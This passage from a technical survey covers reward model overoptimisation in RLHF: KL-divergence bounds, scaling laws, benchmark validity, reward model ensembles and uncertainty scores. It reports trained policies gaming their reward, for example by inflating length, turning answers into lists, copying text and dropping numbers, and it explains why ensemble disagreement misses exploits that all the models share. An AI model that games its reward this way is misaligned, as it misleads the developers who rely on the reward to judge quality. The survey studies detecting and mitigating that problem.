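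Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula for the divergence is an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

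The error comes from drawing the same response more than once. If no single response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 16 and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, the error is at most 0.005 nats. The formula is reliable for long, varied answers but not for yes-or-no questions or a policy that nearly always answers the same way. For these cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the starting policy's probability for the selected response.

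### What later experiments add

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4 and fitted them against the divergence. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but it did not eliminate overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

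Collecting new comparisons during training should delay the decline. If developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a fresh reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, assuming the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. The second round adds $0.69\beta d$, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later found similar diminishing returns in a test with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

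Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ nats, they prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward and $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and a policy that knows only about those can do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of $N$ normally distributed values lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean.

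The rule implies that the divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. It does not give an absolute limit, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. The proof also assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so a comparison gives the policy no information about responses outside the dataset. Real reward models are trained because they do generalise to such responses.

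The experiments support the logarithmic part of the rule fairly well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxies with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ once the researchers added realistic noise to the labels. The evidence for the square root is therefore weaker than the evidence for slow growth. $\sqrt{\log M}$ grew by only 40% as the data grew 500-fold. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

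### Accuracy on shifted prompts and responses

An older and simpler approach is to change the test data and measure how much worse the reward model predicts preferences. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach with a small open reward model and the OpenAI summarisation comparisons. The researchers machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original preference labels.

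They measured calibration as well as accuracy. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the probability it gives to the response it prefers. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence, weighted by the number of comparisons in each band.

| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
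|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did, and calibration got worse only when the responses changed. This is a concern for reinforcement learning, which changes the responses while keeping the prompts fixed.

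LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words to vary the size of the shift. When responses were moderately garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident. When they were very garbled, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. The reward model's confidence was therefore least reliable on moderately garbled responses, which still resembled the training data. An optimised policy presumably produces responses with this degree of shift first.

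The results come from one small model, and the researchers do not claim that random word changes resemble any real shift. In heavily garbled text, the original preference may no longer hold. Translation also alters good and bad responses alike, whereas optimisation selects for responses that the reward model overrates, so the test may well understate the damage.

### Whether benchmarks predict the result of optimisation

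Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, meaning how often it prefers the better response on a fixed set of prompts. Two 2024 papers gave good reason to doubt this practice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, tended to produce worse results after RLHF. Results were more encouraging for best-of-n sampling, where reward models that did better on *RM-Bench* (2024) also selected better answers to coding and mathematics problems.

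*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of the question so far. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users, and for most prompts the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers evaluated 113 reward models on it, then used each one to choose the best of sixteen responses on seven other tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result on those seven tests was 0.87.

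They also trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO policy trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies about as good as the DPO one, so a higher benchmark score made almost no difference above a modest level.

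Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO. The policy came from the Tulu family of models, and results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different model, such as Llama Instruct, or its training prompts were unlike those used for PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own starting policy instead of downloading the reward model itself. In their tests, other benchmarks had the same weakness.

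The high correlation for best-of-n also offers limited reassurance, because choosing the best of sixteen moves the policy by at most 1.84 nats and so tests a reward model only under light optimisation. In the PPO experiments, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each reward model across several training settings. This is a sensible way to compare what each reward model can achieve, but it leaves out what happened after the peak. Two reward models with equal results could differ greatly in how soon the policy starts to decline and how far it falls. A benchmark can help a developer reject a poor reward model, but it doesn't replace monitoring the training run.

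### Where the measurements mislead

The judge may share the reward model's biases. One such bias is favoring longer responses, which many evaluations now correct for, as Sun and van der Schaar note. Using another AI model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward signal based on an AI model's labels inherits that model's blind spots, and a judge from the same family probably has many of them too.

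For example, suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality, with variance 1, a bias that the judge shares, with variance 0.25, and an error specific to the reward model, also with variance 0.25. All three are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. A response with a proxy score of 3 then has an expected quality of 2, and the bias and the error contribute an expected 0.5 each. The judge shares the bias but not the error, so its expected score is 2.5. The developer therefore observes an overestimate of half a point when the real one is a full point. If the policy later gains score only through the shared bias, the proxy and judge scores will rise together, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. Using a judge from a different model family, trained on different labels, reduces the bias they share, and plotting average response length beside the scores catches the most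 common shared bias, a preference for longer responses.

Comparing methods by KL divergence can be misleading. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches and passes the peak gold score at a much higher divergence than best-of-n sampling. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n curve peaks at 6.25 nats, while the same numbers in the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak near 3,000. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, such as its wording, and this adds to the divergence. A small, well-aimed change can have a large effect while adding few nats. A developer therefore can't use a limit that worked for one method to set the limit for another. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes the two methods look more alike, although in Gao and colleagues' experiments reinforcement learning began with a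 larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

Averages can hide a small group of exploits. If 2% of a policy's responses are exploits that are five points worse than before and the other 98% have improved by 0.3, average quality is still up by 0.19. *CriticHack* (2026) reports such a case in robot training with a learned visual reward. The robots' success rate rose while one type of failure became more common, and the simulator recorded both independently of the reward. A test for a falling average would have missed the increase in that failure. The reward model's overall results also hid its poor performance on the cases that training made more frequent.

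*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that how well a policy turns out depends more on the reward model's accuracy among the best responses than on its overall accuracy. This is a reason to compute the difference between the proxy and the judge separately for each type of prompt and for the top 1% of proxy scores, where exploits tend to collect. A random sample can easily miss them. If one response in 200 is an exploit, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none.

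## Disagreement between several reward models

A held-out judge measures the reward model's errors on a sample of responses, but during training developers also need a warning about individual responses. They can get one by training an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons with something incidental changed each time, such as the random seed. The spread of the ensemble's scores for one response is called the disagreement. The models should give similar scores when the comparisons contain enough evidence about that kind of response. Otherwise, each model extrapolates in its own way and the scores should scatter. Disagreement therefore reveals only the errors that differ between models.

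### What to vary

Producing several reward models takes the least compute when only the fine-tuning seed varies. A reward model is usually a pretrained language model with a new output layer, or head, that turns the network's last internal state into a score. The seed sets the head's initial weights and the order of the training comparisons. The models share everything else, including the pretrained network, so they tend to make many of the same errors.

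Developers can also train each model on a different part of the comparisons. The models then differ more, but each has less data to learn from. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, an early test of the method, Coste, Anwar and colleagues gave every model all the data because training on less raises the validation loss and gives poorer results.

Varying the pretraining is the most compute-intensive option. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned every version five times, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

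These models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter ones predicted people's choices between summaries with 71.4% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across the 25. They differed much more in which responses they ranked highest. When two of them each chose the best of 16 summaries, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 40% of the time if they did not. Two random choices would match 6% of the time.

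When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Other reward models built on the same pretrained network scored those choices 1.96 points higher, and models built on different networks scored them 1.68 points higher. Models with a common pretrained network therefore seem to share some errors. Even 1.68 may overestimate the improvement, because all the models were trained on the same labels.

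Few developers can afford to pretrain five networks, but they can start from different published networks or add reward models made by other organisations. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained policies to exploit three leading reward models. Exploits of a Skywork model transferred only weakly to the others, and exploits of two Nemotron models did not transfer between them. This is encouraging, but the training rewarded responses that a second reward model scored low, which probably explains some of the lack of transfer.

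### Combining the scores

Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt on a common scale. Response A is a sound, ordinary answer. Response B is an unfamiliar kind of answer. Response C is long and flattering, and all five models overrate it.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
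| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.04 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 1.94 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.5, 0.8, 3.9, −0.5, 4.3 | 2.60 | 2.05 | −0.5 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.2, 3.0 | 3.04 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 2.94 | 3.0 |

B has a higher mean score than A because its three very high scores outweigh its two low ones. Ranking by the minimum score reverses that order. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean also reverses it, but B stays ahead until the penalty exceeds 0.29 standard deviations.

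Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, from the mean score. B's variance is 4.21, so with a weight of 0.5 its score falls to 0.50, well below A's. With a weight of 0.1, B still scores higher than A, 2.18 to 2.04. Because the variance is in squared units, doubling all the scores doubles the mean but quadruples the penalty, so a weight that suits one set of reward models may be far too strong or too weak for another.

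The median, which Eisenstein and colleagues also tested, ranks B highest of the three. The median only protects against overrating by a minority of the models, and here the three high scores are a majority.

C has the highest mean, minimum and penalised score. Its standard deviation is the same as A's, so any threshold on disagreement that flags C also flags A.

### A common zero

These comparisons make sense only if the five models use the same zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure.

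Suppose the first model's scores for this prompt were all six points lower, at −4.0, −1.5 and −3.0. It would still predict the same preferences. The mean would fall by 1.2 points for every response, so the ranking by mean would not change. But the minimum would be the first model's score for every response, so the minimum rule would follow that model and pick B. The standard deviation would be 2.42 for A and 2.33 for B, so A would look more doubtful than B even though the models agree on A.

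Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the training loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, scores of 102 and 101 add 412 to the loss, while scores of 0.5 and −0.5 add nothing. Both pairs predict the same preference, so training favours the pair centred at zero.

A developer can put already trained reward models on the same scale by scoring several of the starting policy's responses to each prompt, subtracting each model's average for that prompt, and dividing by the model's standard deviation. Otherwise, a model whose scores range twice as widely would count twice as much. Bukharin and colleagues normalised each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, point out that normalising over a whole dataset does not remove offsets that vary from prompt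 to prompt, which can look like disagreement even when the models rank the responses identically.

### Errors that the models share

Afrin and Shihab's analysis explains why C escapes every rule that uses only these scores. In its simplest form, model $j$'s error on a response is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is an error that all the models share and $u_j$ is the model's own. If the parts are independent and there are $J$ models, the error of the mean score, $\bar e$, and the expected variance of the scores for one response, $D$, are

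$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces only the errors specific to each model, and disagreement measures only those errors. Any error the models share remains in the average in full and adds nothing to the disagreement. The models can therefore disagree widely when their average is quite accurate, or agree closely when it is badly wrong.

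The same formulas show how little extra models may add. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two models' errors. An ensemble of $J$ models then reduces the error variance as much as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8 they are worth 1.2. However many models a developer trains, the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

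The error that remains after averaging the models' scores matters more when those scores are used to select a response. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the models have no common offset, the expected overestimate of the best of $K$ responses is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the mean score. For the best of 16, if each model's error has a variance of 1 and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, this limit is 2.35 points for one model, 1.82 for five and 1.67 for infinitely many. The actual overestimates may be smaller, but most of the possible reduction in the limit comes from the first few models.

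Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. The models give C the same scores, around 3, whether its true quality is 3 and they are right or its true quality is 0 and they all overrate it by three points. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human labels or a test of whether the answer is correct.

A stronger judge can supply this evidence, but its mistakes distort the estimate. The developer calculates every model's error by subtracting the same judge's score, so any noise in that score appears in all the errors and looks like a shared fault. If the true shared variance is 0.5 and the judge's error has a variance of 0.3, the estimate is 0.8. Using two judges with independent errors solves this, because the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors leaves out the noise of both, but closely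 related language models are unlikely to have independent errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models mitigates reward hacking when the models are independent approximations of the true reward. Models that differ only in their training seeds share labels and a pretrained network, so only the variation due to the seeds is independent. Their average converges on what the models have in common, including any bias from the labels or the pretrained network.

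### Two early experiments

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion, and proxy reward models ranging from 7 million to 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiment, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. Each ensemble consisted of five reward models fine-tuned with different seeds.

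In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score above that of the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty showed overoptimisation. The mean showed some when the labels were noisy, which fits the example, since a few very high scores can raise the average.

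Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO than in best-of-n. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. The choice of rule for combining scores also mattered more than in best-of-n. Against policies optimised with single 1.3-billion-parameter models, PPO policies trained with the variance penalty won 63.1% of comparisons and those trained with the mean won 56.2%. The corresponding win rates in best-of-n were 73.8% and 72.3%.

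Four models did about as well as five, and three did noticeably worse. Validation loss was a poor way to choose a single model instead of using several. The model with the highest loss did not overoptimise in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third, factually consistent news summaries, they used labels for individual examples. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model. When they used a single 3-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. Taking the lowest of these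 five scores instead, a more cautious method, gave 88.3%, although it did slightly better than averaging with the smallest models.

The two kinds of ensemble differed more in reinforcement learning. The table shows the larger model's average score for assistant policies trained against 220-million-parameter reward models, with ensemble members' scores combined by averaging.

| Weight of KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
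|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong KL penalty, the three methods perform similarly. As the penalty weakens, the single model fails first, then the ensemble of fine-tuning seeds. The ensemble of pretraining seeds is the most robust, but it also declines at the weakest penalty. These scores may overstate how well all three methods perform, because the larger model was trained on the same comparisons. There was more reward hacking in reinforcement learning when the second judge was used, a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen the comparisons.

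The researchers then found five habits that the trained policies had developed even when the ensemble's reward models were pretrained from different seeds. Answers in the form of a list rose from about 8% in the comparison data to roughly 50%. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. In the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which left less to get wrong. The individual reward models all rewarded these habits, so their scores did not disagree.

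Some of these habits exaggerate preferences in the labels, where people chose slightly longer summaries and slightly preferred copied text. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so their frequency in the data doesn't explain the bias. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble estimates uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

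### Why the results differ

Coste and colleagues concluded that combining an ensemble's scores conservatively practically eliminates overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The choice of seeds cannot explain the more optimistic result, because Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, which produces less diverse ensembles than varying the pretraining seed. This lower diversity explains why ensembles of that kind fell short in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

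The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. In the synthetic experiment, the gold model defines quality, so a habit it rewards cannot count as an exploit. The proxies' errors come from their small size, the limited data and the flipped labels. All five models received the same flipped labels, but random flips have no consistent pattern to learn, so their effect probably varies with the seed. Human labels can contain consistent biases, which every model in the ensemble learns.

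The two studies also differed in model family, policy and length of training, and neither isolated the effect of the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly to convergence at a given KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues usually stopped after 3,000 steps. But the ensembles of Coste and colleagues remained stable in a run of 10,000 steps, so training time alone probably does not explain the difference.

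Later work suggests that using different model families does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using four language models from different families as evaluators, including the policy's own model. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when asked to judge a solution. This reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, and accuracy rose at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The evaluators were prompted models rather than reward models trained on comparisons. The experiment also only averaged their answers, so it did not test whether their disagreement would have signalled the drop in accuracy.

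### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need five times the training and memory of one, and all five have to score each response. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared this design with two that need fewer resources.

The ensemble that takes the least compute shares one network and gives each member its own head. For a 7-billion-parameter network with an internal state of 4,096 numbers, five heads add about 20,000 parameters, and one pass through the network produces all five scores. But the members differ only in the weights they apply to the same internal state, so if the network represents two responses almost identically, every head will give them similar scores.

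The other design uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices, called an adapter, to the layers of a shared network. Five adapters with 20 million parameters each would add 1.4% to a 7-billion-parameter model. *RewardUQ* describes the same construction for estimating uncertainty, with a separate head on each adapter. Adapters save memory, but they save less computation than shared heads because each adapter changes the internal states and so needs its own pass through the network.

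Zhang and colleagues built ensembles of three reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Training only the adapters worked badly because the underlying network had never learned to predict rewards. The researchers therefore trained the whole network with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained the adapters on another. In best-of-n sampling, the adapter ensemble did as well as three separate models, and both beat a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the adapter ensemble scored 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and the one trained with the shared-network heads scored 4.20. The reported uncertainties were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging the ensemble's rewards gave similar results to using a lower confidence bound (the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation).

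Adapters that start from the same network may end up too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters' weights apart. This takes much less compute than varying the pretraining, but adapters with different weights can still make the same errors. If a bias in the labels helps predict people's choices, training still tends to teach it to every adapter.

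Another approach is to average the models' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single reward model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) tested merging two models trained with different random seeds. On the RewardBench benchmark, merging slightly improved an ordinary reward model and helped a model with a regression loss more, but it worsened a third type, which was trained by maximum likelihood to output a distribution of scores.

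In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the variety of an ensemble into one network. They copy the network's feed-forward layers into eight parallel versions, called experts, train these on preference data, and merge them back into an ordinary reward model. One expert is always active and keeps a weight of 0.75 in the merge. Training takes about twice as long as it does for a single reward model, while an ensemble of four takes four times as long. The merged model scores a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as a single model, while the ensemble takes 1,544 milliseconds.

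In PPO, the merged models with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than the four-model ensembles, but their gold scores also fell after a peak. Direct comparisons were less decisive: the policy trained with the six-expert version beat the one trained with the ensemble mean in 22.0% of cases, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest, while the four-expert version lost more often than it won. The reward models were small, and a single one predicted people's choices on the helpfulness test with 44.6% accuracy, worse than guessing, so a larger model might benefit less.

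Merging several reward models into one may make the result harder to exploit, but it leaves only one score. A developer who wants to use disagreement as a warning has to keep the separate models, at least for checking.

### An alarm or a penalty

Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models was a much better sign of poor quality in adversarial responses than in ordinary ones. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold model's score. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses from the starting policy and −0.70 for responses from an adversarial policy, which they had trained to make one reward model's score high and the other's low.

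The result for ordinary responses agrees with earlier work by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's error. If the starting policy's responses are all reasonably familiar to the reward models, small differences in disagreement probably come from randomness in training and carry little information about quality.

Bukharin and colleagues do not specify which quantity had the −0.70 correlation with the gold score. They use one symbol both for the standard deviation of the two scores and for the first score minus a multiple of the second. The low correlation on ordinary responses suggests it was the standard deviation, since the second score should have tracked the gold score to some degree. On the adversarial responses, the first model's scores were high by design, so large disagreement mostly meant a low score from the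 second model. The correlation shows that large disagreement is a useful warning when it occurs. But the adversary searched only for responses on which the models differed, so the correlation cannot be used to estimate how many exploits would go unflagged because both models overrate them.

These results support using disagreement as an alarm. A developer can measure it on the starting policy's responses, set a threshold near the top of that range, and ignore anything below it. Bukharin and colleagues set theirs 1.96 standard deviations above the starting policy's average. If disagreement is normally distributed, about 2.5% of ordinary responses exceed that level, or 250 in 10,000. Checking only responses with the top 5% of proxy scores would cut these false alarms to about 12, if score and disagreement are unrelated among ordinary responses. An alarm doesn't establish that the response is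 bad, because the three models that scored B highly may be right.

A continuous penalty also affects responses below the threshold. Suppose one ordinary response has a mean score of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and another has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 1.7 and 1.8, so the second response now ranks higher, although such a small difference in disagreement is almost no evidence of a difference in quality. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that such a penalty may add noise to policy training. Eisenstein and colleagues found mixed results. At the weakest KL penalty in the table above, subtracting the standard deviation raised the score from 0.04 to 0.24 for fine-tuning seeds but lowered it from 1.22 to 0.64 for pretraining seeds.

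Coste and colleagues' success with a penalty is easier to reconcile with this because their penalty used the variance. With a weight of 0.5, it subtracts 0.02 points for a standard deviation of 0.2 and 0.08 for one of 0.4, so the first response above stays ahead. B's standard deviation of 2.05 lowers its score by 2.1 points. A variance penalty therefore works much like an alarm, since it barely changes the scores of ordinary responses but greatly lowers those of the most disputed. A developer could get a similar effect by subtracting only the part of the standard deviation above a threshold.

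Average disagreement can also signal a problem with the whole training run. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score with clean labels, the variance between the reward models' scores nearly tripled. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models' rankings of a policy's responses became less similar as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining.

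Penalising disagreement makes it a weaker warning sign. With noisy labels, the variance between the models' scores rose about 2.5-fold when the reward was their mean, but only about 20% when it included a variance penalty. The gold scores suggest that much of this improvement was real, but a policy can also keep disagreement low by exploiting errors that all the models share. Developers who want to penalise disagreement and still use it as a warning sign can leave one or two reward models out of the training reward and compare their scores with the ensemble's. These models should be built on a different pretrained network and, if possible, trained on different labels, because a model that differs only in its seed would probably overrate many of the same responses.

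## Uncertainty and novelty scores from a single reward model

Many developers cannot afford to train several reward models, and some have only one, downloaded from another organisation. A single reward model can still produce two kinds of warning. An uncertainty score estimates how far off the reward might be, and a novelty score measures how much a response differs from those in the training data. A familiar kind of response can have a high uncertainty score despite its low novelty score, because labellers disagreed about it. A response with a high novelty score can still be very good.

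### The Bayesian linear head

A reward model's head computes a response's score by multiplying each number in the network's last internal state, the embedding $z$, by a weight and adding up the results: $r = \theta^\top z$. Ordinary training keeps only the best-fitting weights $\theta$, while a Bayesian linear head keeps a probability distribution over the weights that remain plausible given the comparisons. The spread of a response's score under that distribution is the score's uncertainty.

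The developer starts from a prior in which each weight is normally distributed around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. The comparisons then make some weights more plausible than others. The resulting distribution has no simple formula, so developers use a Laplace approximation, which centres a normal distribution on the most probable weights and matches its width to the curvature there. If a small change to a weight makes the observed choices much less probable, the distribution is narrow in that direction. *RewardUQ*, which compares several uncertainty methods, uses this form:

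$$H = \lambda I + \sum (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

The sum is over the training comparisons, and $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. Each comparison adds evidence only in the direction in which its two embeddings differ.

Suppose the embedding has two features and $\lambda = 1$. In 100 comparisons, the responses differ by one unit in the first feature, and in one other comparison, they differ by one unit in the second. Then $H = \mathrm{diag}(101, 2)$. A response with embedding (3, 0) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{9/101} = 0.30$, and one with embedding (0, 3) has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{9/2} = 2.12$. The two embeddings are equally far from zero, but the comparisons provide almost no evidence about the second feature.

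The labels do not appear in $H$. A hundred comparisons give the same uncertainty whether people split evenly or agreed, so $u$ measures epistemic uncertainty, not aleatoric uncertainty. It therefore does not detect a bias that the labels consistently support. If the first feature is length, a long response gets an uncertainty of 0.30 no matter how much the reward model overrates it.

The exact Laplace formula multiplies each comparison's term by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the choice. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving this factor out, so that developers can add new comparisons to $H$ without recalculating the old terms. Because the factor is never more than 0.25, leaving it out makes the uncertainty too small. With a factor of 0.25 throughout, $H$ would be $\mathrm{diag}(26, 1.25)$ and the two uncertainties would be 0.59 and 2.68. It is safer to use $u$ only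 for ranking responses until tests on held-out data have set its scale.

Comparisons establish only differences between scores, while $u$ measures the uncertainty of a single score. For example, if two answers to the same prompt have embeddings (1, 3) and (0, 3), each score has an uncertainty of 2.12. The difference between the scores has an uncertainty of only 0.10, because it depends only on the difference between the embeddings, (1, 0). When a developer wants to know whether one response is better than another, it therefore makes more sense to put the difference between their embeddings into the formula.

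The method takes little extra computation. Hahami and colleagues point out that it needs one pass through the network and one multiplication by a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the size of the embedding. For $d = 4{,}096$, the matrix step takes about 17 million multiplications, which is negligible next to running a 7-billion-parameter network. The method's main weakness is that it can't distinguish an exploit from a good answer if the network gives them nearly the same embedding, because both then get nearly the same score and uncertainty.

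### Adapters and dropout

A Laplace approximation can also cover weights deeper in the network. Calculating curvature for all of them is usually intractable, so developers restrict it to a small set, such as the weights of a LoRA adapter. The uncertainty becomes

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{g^\top H^{-1} g}$$

where $g$ lists how much the score changes for a small change in each adapter weight, and $H$ is the curvature over those weights. For a linear head, $g$ is simply the embedding, so the linear head is a special case. Because adapters alter the embedding itself, this version can express some doubt about the features as well as about the weights on them. Like the linear head, it estimates epistemic uncertainty. The difficulty is size. For an adapter with 20 million weights, $H$ would have 400 trillion entries, so developers have to approximate it again, for instance by ignoring interactions between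 layers. *RewardUQ* lists the adapter version among existing methods but does not test it.

Dropout sampling avoids $H$ altogether. The developer sets a random fraction of the embedding's numbers to zero, scales up the rest to compensate, and calculates the score. Repeating this with different random choices, called masks, gives a set of scores whose standard deviation serves as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies the method to a language model trained with DPO, which has no separate reward head. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the implied reward is

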